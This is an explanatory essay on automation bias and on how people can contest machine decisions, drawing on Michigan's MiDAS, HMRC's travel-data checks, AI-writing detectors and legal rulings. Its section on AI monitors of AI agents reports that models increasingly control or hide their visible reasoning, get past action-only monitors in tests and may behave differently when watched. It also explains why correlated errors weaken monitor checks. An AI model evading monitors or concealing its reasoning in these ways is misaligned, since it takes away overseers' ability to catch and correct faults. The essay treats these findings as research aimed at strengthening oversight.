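Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. MiDAS could decide by itself that someone had committed fraud, and between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system often accused people without all the information it needed because of a problem with importing data.

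People who disagreed had to appeal, but the state's Auditor General found that many of the accused had never received notice (Michigan Public, 2016). Some faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). An advocate told the station that people took time off work to attend fraud hearings, only to see the cases dismissed.

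Several error rates are in circulation, and they measure different things:

- A state review of some of the cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to decisions made by the computer.
- Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. Those who appeal probably have better cases than those who do not.
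- In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced that it had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, out of about 28,000 decided between 2013 and 2015.

None of these error rates covers all 53,633 cases, but even if the lowest were typical, nearly half of the people the state accused of fraud would have been innocent.

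Appeals, local reporters and the Auditor General's audits exposed the errors. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency promised in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. By then MiDAS had been issuing findings for almost two years.

### Child benefit and missing return flights

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began stopping child benefit for parents who appeared to have moved abroad. The Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger records. If the records showed a parent flying out and not returning for at least 12 weeks, HMRC suspended the benefit and asked for proof that the parent lived in the UK.

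*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, explains why this inference was weak. The airline records listed people who meant to fly, including some who cancelled. They did not cover parents who came home by ferry, by train or across the land border from Ireland.

HMRC knew that travel records alone could not show where somebody lived. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped the case if the parent was still working in the UK. Even so, 1,411 of the 3,656 parents whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. HMRC judged the pilot a success because 61% were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. Its performance indicators counted suspected fraud and money saved.

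The full scheme kept the immediate suspension but moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Employees agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risk. New enquiries then rose from a few hundred a week in August to more than 5,000 in late October.

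Parents had a month to reply. Those who had flown to another European country, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC asked for evidence such as travel tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. When it eventually ran a simpler version of the payroll check, the check cleared 5,327 parents at once. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 parents as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive, Marks (2026). The conclusion drawn from the travel records was therefore wrong in about three out of five cases.

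The figure of 9,300 depends partly on how HMRC treated parents who did not reply. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), John-Paul Marks told MPs in January that in 5,600 open cases the parent had not answered letters or calls and so was "deemed to have left the country". The number classed as ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, as HMRC closed most of the remaining cases. Many of these parents probably had emigrated, but a parent who missed the letter or gave up on the form would be counted in the same way. HMRC may also have wrongly classed some parents as eligible, since from the autumn it let them confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

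Northern Ireland had the worst results, with 744 of the 826 parents who received an enquiry (90%) turning out to be eligible. Many people there use Dublin airport, and someone who flew out of Belfast and back to Dublin would seem never to have returned. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reports a senior official's explanation that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. That is unconvincing if the pilot's error rate was similar to the later one, because about 126 of the 140 would have been wrong. The payroll check might have removed many of these errors before anyone counted them, which would have been a reason to keep the check.

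HMRC noticed the problem in October, when calls from parents increased, although its general count of child benefit complaints did not rise. Journalists also found families whom the scheme had wrongly flagged, including one flagged over a trip it never took (The Detail, *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*). Over the following weeks HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and backdated the payments it owed.

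The scheme did find thousands of people who should not have been receiving the benefit, and HMRC puts the saving at £60 million. HMRC restarted it in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, uses more travel data and gives parents a month to reply before they lose any money. In almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed after the restart, the claimant was ineligible. Most parents who are wrongly matched now have to do some paperwork but don't lose income, so HMRC can use the same imperfect data with much less harm.

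### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists call the tendency to make two kinds of error automation bias. The HMRC staff who suspended payments to eligible parents made errors of commission, because they acted on a wrong output. An error of omission is a failure to notice something that the machine did not report. HMRC made one if a parent emigrated by ferry and it kept paying because no flight appeared in the records.

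*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment that used a simple flight simulator to compare people who had a computer to help them monitor the flight with people who did not. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. The detailed figures are in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

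Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could catch every error.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
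| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on the 88 events that the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid did better overall but much worse when the aid was wrong. They followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Similarly, an agency that installed a fraud detector might become more accurate overall while its staff became less likely to notice when the detector flagged the wrong person.

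The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was actually 94%, but they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Warning officials that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little to stop them from acting on those mistakes.

Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. Trained people making decisions that matter to them might behave differently.

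### When people follow a machine and when they resist it

Research suggests that people often defer to automated decisions. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers are paid by the task, so they gain by finishing quickly. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The difference could come from knowledge, motivation or both, because the experts usually had more of each.

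*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task in which they received AI advice. In easy cases where the advice was wrong, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it, after adjusting for age, sex, experience with AI, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The difference may reflect military training or the kind of person who applies to West Point.

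Judges also seem fairly resistant to deferring to automated tools. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on risk assessment tools, which estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The first randomised trial in real courts covered 1,891 cases and found no effect on the main outcomes. The review finds no sign elsewhere in the research that judges use such tools as a shortcut. This is reassuring about automation bias, but the trial's result would be much the same whether judges examined each score carefully or ignored it. If they ignored a good tool, defendants lost any benefit it could have brought.

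Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for reluctance to use an algorithm, even one that outperforms people. Experience with the system can produce it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about AI models that rely on software scanners, also summarises research on people in which false alarms often lead them to stop using a system. An official may start dismissing correct alerts after many wrong ones, but only if she learns that those were wrong. At HMRC, the staff who opened a case had no payroll check to show whether an alert was wrong, and the parents' replies arrived weeks later.

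The effort of correcting a suggestion also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The official who must write a reason for each rejected alert faces similar extra work, and also risks her manager disagreeing with her.

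*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites earlier experiments that disagree about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. It also cites research in which people with less confidence in their own ability sought more advice. That is a reason to worry about temporary staff, who may doubt themselves more than the system. A heavy caseload can also do harm without any psychological bias. If checking an alert takes forty minutes and an official has eight minutes for each, even a sceptical official will have to accept most alerts unchecked.

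Explaining an output does not reliably stop people from over-relying on it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on a system more even when it is wrong. They reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. Another method is to make people record their own decision before they see the machine's. HMRC's staff could not have done that with travel records alone, because the match was their only reason to look at a particular parent and their only basis for a decision.

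### A human in the loop

Organisations often respond to such failures by promising that a person will review every output. The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as telling good outputs from bad ones, and that the policies make faulty systems seem safe. An agency can then adopt a tool it would otherwise struggle to justify, and blame the reviewing official when something goes wrong.

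HMRC's scheme supports his second point. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff took the decisions to suspend payments and end entitlement. That may be accurate, but those staff suspended all 23,794 claims in the first rollout, and three in five of the parents turned out to be eligible. Staff could hardly have done better with the information they had, because a record of a flight out does not show a return by ferry.

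Green's claim about human ability is too broad, since the experts in several experiments did resist bad advice, but his proposal does not depend on that claim. He would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit its case for public approval. This rule would permit human review that had been tested. The process would be slow, and an agency that could not afford the research might abandon a useful tool.

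An overseer can be tested largely by measuring how often she accepts correct outputs and how often she catches incorrect ones, the two measurements identified in *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026). A manager could measure both by adding cases with known answers to an official's ordinary work. If the official followed wrong alerts as often as Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, she would miss about 65% of them.

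Williams, who works for a New York appeal court, finds that the state's courts have rules about review but not this kind of evidence. Under a rule that judges there may adopt, lawyers must "carefully review" documents written with AI and make sure that they cite no invented cases. A lawyer can check for invented cases by looking up each citation, but can find an important precedent that the AI left out only by doing the research again. Review can therefore catch errors of commission much more easily than errors of omission.

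Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway, so the power to reverse an output, with time and information to use it, probably helps more than a warning about automation bias.

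Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. A second person helps only if they contribute something the first did not. The officers' review of the images did not prevent Alvi Choudhury's arrest.

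The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as deciding who can receive public benefits. The Act covers only AI, and its recitals exclude software that just carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to it.

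The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

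The court held that when SCHUFA produced a credit score, that was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the lender would have had to answer for an automated decision. SCHUFA could have said that it only supplied a number, and the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, could have said that a person made the choice. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan.

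This test depends on what people do with an output, not on whether someone's name is on the decision. For HMRC, the result would depend on how often officials who received a match left the payments alone. The judgment does not bind British courts, which stopped being subject to new EU rulings after Brexit, and it does not specify how much reliance is too much. A claimant would also need figures on how often officials had disagreed with the system, which normally only the agency would hold.

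## AI systems used to monitor people and other AI systems

The fraud alerts, travel matches and credit scores that officials and lenders relied on all counted against somebody. When an AI system that monitors people or other AI systems for wrongdoing or error raises no flag, the people in charge usually assume that nothing is wrong. The absence of a flag is also an output, but it is easier to overlook than an alert.

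Someone accused because of a flag has a reason to dispute it, but nobody has a similar reason to dispute an all-clear. For example, a student whose chatbot wrote an essay will not complain that the university's software failed to detect it. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, acknowledges in its *Casework note* that it cannot tell from its data how much AI use universities miss.

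All-clears from a useless monitor can also look reliable. Suppose a company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) do 100,000 jobs a week, and an agent does something seriously unauthorised in 10 of them. A monitor that never raised a flag would give 100,000 all-clears, and 99.99% of them would be correct. If a monitor caught nine of the ten, 99.999% of its all-clears would be correct. The overseer needs to know the miss rate, the share of real faults that the monitor lets through. It is 100% for the first monitor and 10% for the second.

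### Detecting AI writing

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text, partly from how predictable the wording is. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added a detector in April 2023. The company has said that the detector wrongly attributes a fifth or more of the text to AI in fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Even at that rate, checking 75,000 human-written essays could lead to up to 750 false accusations.

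Independent tests of other detectors have given very different results. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam before chatbots were common. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI writing, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector it tested had error rates close to zero, while an open-source one did much worse.

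Detectors have evidently improved, and a university that chose the best one would make far fewer false accusations than the 2023 results suggest. But neither study measured the error rate of Turnitin's detector, the software used in most of the disputes described here. Both studies also used passages written by either a person or a model, and many disputed essays are harder to classify. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student had used the writing assistant Grammarly, believing that the rules allowed it because English was not their first language. A detector might correctly identify software's influence on the wording, but it could not show whether the student had broken a rule.

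### The Australian Catholic University cases

Internal documents from Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The news article *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student whom the university took six months to clear. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job.

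A report attributed 84% of an essay by another student, a trainee paramedic, to AI. The student asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Accused students told Bergin they had to prove their innocence, and ACU staff had emailed some of them asking for notes and internet search histories. The university told her it no longer makes such requests.

ACU disputes part of this account. A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true if staff opened cases based on a score and dropped them later, but opening a case already harms the student.

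The university also said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. These figures are hard to reconcile with the internal ones. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. At most 600 confirmed breaches could then be unrelated to AI, which limits the total to about 1,200 and leaves more than half of the referrals neither dismissed nor confirmed. Either the 90% figure is too high, as ACU maintains, or many accusations of AI use ended in some other way, such as a finding of ordinary plagiarism.

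The quarter of cases that ACU dismissed is not a false-positive rate either, because some of those students may have used AI without leaving enough proof, and some of the students it found guilty may have been innocent. Usually nothing that happens later shows who wrote an essay, whereas a parent whom HMRC wrongly believed to have emigrated could prove that she was still in the country.

ACU announced in its notice *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) that it would switch off the detector from 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot. By then, ACU had known of problems with the detector for more than a year, according to internal documents that Bergin saw.

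### Who has to prove what

Under the OIA's casework note, the university must prove misconduct on the balance of probability. The university should hand over all relevant evidence, including the detector's report, and those deciding the case should understand the software's limitations. They should also consider whether they are treating a disability or a second language as a sign of AI use.

The OIA applied these principles to an autistic student's complaint in another case summary, *AI and academic misconduct*. The university's panel had compared the student's essay with earlier work, but had not shared some of that evidence or properly considered the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The software had previously flagged another essay that the university accepted was the student's own work. If a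 detector wrongly flags someone's usual style as AI writing, it is likely to do so again, so a second flag against that student should be given little weight.

*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another complaint, which the OIA partly upheld. A student explained that they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native English speakers.

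A university can accept the legal burden of proof and still presume that a flag is right. A flag often leads to a viva, an oral examination to test whether the student understands the essay. The student who had used Grammarly did poorly at a viva, but complained that it was held long after the essay, much of which they had forgotten. The OIA upheld that complaint too. An article from Newcastle University argues that investigators who know about a flag may interpret everything that follows in light of it. A university could reduce this risk by having someone who has not seen the score conduct the viva.

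Suspicions that a student used AI are sometimes correct. In another OIA case, a student told examiners at a viva that AI had helped write the dissertation, and the OIA rejected the student's later complaint. It also rejected a complaint from an MBA student who used a detector to argue that AI had written part of a marker's feedback. The university said its staff had used a standard template. Templates can make human writing predictable, which is a good reason to distrust a detector's score, whether the university or the student relies on it.

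According to Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a student at Adelphi University in the United States won a lawsuit against the university after it punished him over an essay that Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated.

### How developers use all-clears

AI developers have a similar problem with their own models, except that they worry more about missed faults than false accusations. An agent may make a mistake, exceed its instructions or do something its developer would have forbidden. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while working.

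Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors models used internally. The monitoring includes automated reviews of the models' past actions, and the report covers how Anthropic tested those reviews. The company rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, as low, having previously rated it as very low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed on balance that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling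 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version, which Anthropic had withheld from the public one, led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion without relying much on the monitor's finding of no problems. METR's main reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve, which will make the monitoring more important. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR did not test the monitoring itself.

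Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to screen for requests that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an earlier gap in this screening that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If a classifier had instead wrongly blocked chemistry students, they would probably have complained within days.

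### Monitors that have less to see

A monitor's track record can go out of date even if nobody changes the monitor, because the models it watches change. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts and warned that some useful ways of overseeing AI could stop working as models developed. The institute then tracked this in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

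Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves the monitor with less to read. Recent models were also better than older ones at controlling what their written reasoning revealed when testers asked them to. In a simulated test, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

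These results come from tests in which researchers told the models what to do. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), the institute gave no figures for how often models control their reasoning this way in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the decline would reverse without intervention. A developer's test of its monitor on last year's models is weak evidence of what the monitor would catch this year.

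### Asking another AI to check

A developer that doubts its monitor might add another AI system to check the same work. The second system helps less if it misses the same faults as the first.

Suppose agents commit 1,000 faults, and the monitor and the checker each miss 10% of them. The monitor misses 100. If the checker's misses are independent of the monitor's, it misses 10% of those 100, so both miss 10 faults. If the checker misses 80% of the faults the monitor missed, both miss 80.

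| | Independent misses | Checker repeats 80% of the monitor's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's misses among the 900 faults the monitor caught | 90 | 20 |
| Checker's misses among the 100 faults the monitor missed | 10 | 80 |
| Checker's overall miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Faults that get past both | 10 (1%) | 80 (8%) |

In general, the share of faults that both systems miss is the monitor's miss rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate *on the faults the monitor missed*. The checker's overall miss rate is the same in both columns, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart. To find out what the checker adds, testers have to try it on the faults the monitor missed.

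False flags can overlap in the same way. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 exam essays. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been no more than about 3. A university that checked one detector's result against several of the others would have accused many of the same innocent students, with more confidence.

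Language models tend to share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong answers and each model picked one at random, they would agree about a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

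The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas the 80% in the invented example is how often one fails when the other has failed. Exam questions also differ from a long record of an agent's work. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that two models' errors are independent, and they suggest that buying the checker from a different company only partly solves the problem.

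An AI judge, a model that grades the output of other models, may also favour work like its own. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Some of this preference is deserved, because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved preference from bias by using mathematics, factual and coding tasks with checkable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, but they were also more biased towards their own wrong answers than weaker models were towards theirs. Making a model reason at length before judging reduced the bias.

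Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment in Claude models. Claude might well find an inconsistency that staff missed, and any such criticism is useful because people can check it. A review that found nothing wrong would add little independent support for the assessment.

### Why use AI monitors at all

People cannot read everything that AI agents do. If reviewers at the invented company can read 1,000 of the week's 100,000 jobs, perfect reviewers choosing at random will find about 1% of the faults. An AI monitor that checks every job and misses half the faults will find fifty times as many, and the reviewers can then spend their time on the jobs it flags. Monitors also work at night and can stop an action before it does harm. A developer that rejected every imperfect monitor would be less safe.

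This is a strong argument for using the monitor, but it does not justify treating the jobs it clears as safe. A developer can act on the flags while planning for faults the monitor misses, for example by limiting what the agents can do.

The argument is weaker for universities, which can assess students through supervised exams or oral questions. These show what a student knows without anyone having to estimate who wrote an essay. But they take staff time, and lecturers who judge essays by instinct may be as unfair to second-language writers as a detector is. A well-tested detector could still help a lecturer decide which students to talk to, provided the lecturer does not start the conversation by assuming guilt.

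### What would justify trusting an all-clear

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. A developer could justify a presumption that its monitor is right when it reports no fault by measuring how often the monitor misses faults that testers have planted. If the monitor caught all of 300 planted faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule (where *n* is the number of faults planted).

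Reading a random sample of cleared jobs is also useful because it may reveal a kind of fault that no tester thought of, but it cannot replace planted faults when real ones are rare. Even if the invented company's monitor were switched off, reviewers who read 1,000 random jobs a week would find no faults in about nine weeks out of ten.

Tests with planted faults cover only the misconduct that testers imagined, and a monitor that catches an obvious theft of data may still miss a small, deliberate error in a safety report. Some models also behave differently when someone is monitoring them, so their conduct during a test may not match their conduct at work. Someone other than the monitor's builder should choose the faults and include difficult ones from real incidents.

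If a monitor passed such tests, its developer could reasonably leave most of the jobs it cleared unread. The presumption that the monitor is reliable should cover only the kinds of fault included in the tests, and should end when the developer changes the monitor or the models it watches. A checker would need its own test result on faults the monitor missed.

A detector's flags would have to meet conditions like those for Daniel's face match, including separate false-positive rates for second-language writers and students with relevant disabilities. Even if the figures were excellent, a flag would only justify asking the student questions.

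### A monitored model is not a defendant

The comparison with courts works much better for students, who can lose a degree over a false flag, than for AI models. A court demands strong proof because it may punish an innocent person, but a developer that pauses a model on weak evidence loses some computing time and a few hours of an engineer's work. The developer can therefore investigate on slight suspicion and keep a model away from sensitive work until tests show that it is safe. This reverses the presumption of innocence without treating anybody unfairly. If a flag leads to action against a person, such as the employee who gave the model its instructions, that person needs the same protection as a student.

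The comparison also fails because a developer has no opponent. In a trial, each side has a reason to look for faults in the other's evidence. A developer owns both the monitor and the model, and can release a product if the monitor finds no problems. Most of the people whom a missed fault might harm are outside the company and do not know that the monitor exists.

Outside reviewers can take on part of the opponent's role, but they depend on the company for access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review but made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how far AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic did redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic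 had made redactions, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

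## What a person needs to contest a machine's output

Ruth, an invented benefit claimant, lives alone in Flat 3A of a divided house in England. A fraud model gives her a high risk score because its data show two working adults in her home. The second adult is her neighbour in Flat 3B. The agency's software drops the letter after a flat number when it imports address records, so the model treats the two flats as one household. An official accepts the flag, stops Ruth's benefit of £150 a week and asks her to repay the £7,800 she received over the past year.

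Ruth has a strong motive to object, but she has to learn that the agency used a model, find out why it picked her, and get the records that would show the fault. She may need an expert to read them. Once she has raised a real doubt, the agency should have to prove its case to a reviewer who has not already accepted the score. Meanwhile, she has to pay her rent. Even if she wins, the agency may go on treating other people in divided houses as if they lived together.

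### Notice that a machine was used

If the agency tells Ruth only that it has reviewed her circumstances, she will probably assume someone has misread her earnings. She will send payslips, which have nothing to do with the flag.

Some people never learn that a machine picked them out. NACDL's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a submission from an association of American defence lawyers, explains that police use new technology to find suspects and sometimes do not tell the defence. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the defendant could ask for information about a facial recognition program only because he knew it had identified him. A New Jersey appeal court held that the program's design and the database it searched were relevant to its reliability, and that the court could not judge whether the evidence would help him without seeing that material.

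An agency can give notice in one sentence of a letter, but the person has to receive the letter. In Michigan, many of the people accused of fraud through MiDAS never received theirs.

### Reasons she can check

If the agency tells Ruth that her claim had "features associated with fraud", she cannot check that. A copy of the model's code would be even less useful to her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a more useful standard. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, but according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the earlier SCHUFA judgment had not settled how much. In February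 2025 the court ruled that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court said that handing over an algorithm would not be enough, and suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

For Ruth, such an explanation might be that the model would not have flagged her if its records had shown one adult at her address. She would see the mistake at once, because she knows who lives in her flat. Robodebt's victims could see what was wrong with income averaging once they knew the government was using it. Explanations sometimes make officials trust a wrong output more, but officials usually lack this first-hand knowledge of the facts.

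Companies object that explanations reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that objects must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

Agencies also worry, reasonably, that detailed reasons will help people cheat. A couple who learn that the model counts adults at an address might register one of them somewhere else. But Ruth needs to know only which facts about her mattered. The agency can keep the model's exact threshold secret and check some claimants at random so that nobody can be sure of avoiding scrutiny.

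### What data protection and AI law give her

Article 22 of the GDPR contains the restriction on solely automated decisions that was at issue in SCHUFA. Under the same article, an organisation that relies on a contract or on the person's explicit consent to make such a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as a benefits law might, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

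The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Organisations can automate most significant decisions, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the decision had "no meaningful human involvement". Ruth's agency would say that an official accepted the flag, much as HMRC said that its staff decided to suspend child benefit. She would have to show that the official's involvement was not meaningful, which would be hard without figures on how often officials reject flags.

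Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if an official also considered the case. The person affected can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If Ruth lived in the EU, the article would probably cover her case, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. But it would not give her a right to have anyone reconsider the decision. The agency might also explain the model accurately without mentioning the import software, which contains the fault.

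### Error records and source code

Suppose an office in another town reported the missing letters in March, and a technician logged the fault as low priority. If Ruth could see that entry, she could explain the flag in one sentence. Without it, she would be in much the same position as Seema Misra's expert, who could only suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong.

New Jersey courts have let defendants go beyond error logs and inspect the software itself. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest, the breath-testing machine whose many programming errors Roth describes. A retired judge heard four months of testimony and found the machine reliable in February 2007, before the defendants had examined its source code. The Supreme Court then sent the case back to him so that they could. Its 2007 *State v. Chun* order gave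 an independent software house ninety days to report on the code.

The inspection found a fault that could produce a false result. The Alcotest measures each breath sample with both infrared light and a fuel cell. It normally takes two samples, and adds a third if the first two disagree too much. It should then report the lowest reading from the samples that agree, truncated to two decimal places. But the programmer had left room for only four readings, not the six that three samples produce, so the machine could lose the second fuel-cell reading.

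These invented readings show why that matters to a driver:

| Breath sample | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Second | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.082 | 0.081 |

The second and third samples agree, and their lowest reading is 0.079, so the machine should report 0.07. If it loses that reading, it uses the next lowest, 0.081, and reports 0.08, New Jersey's legal limit. The driver could not easily have spotted the mistake, because working out the correct figure from the printout required special calculations.

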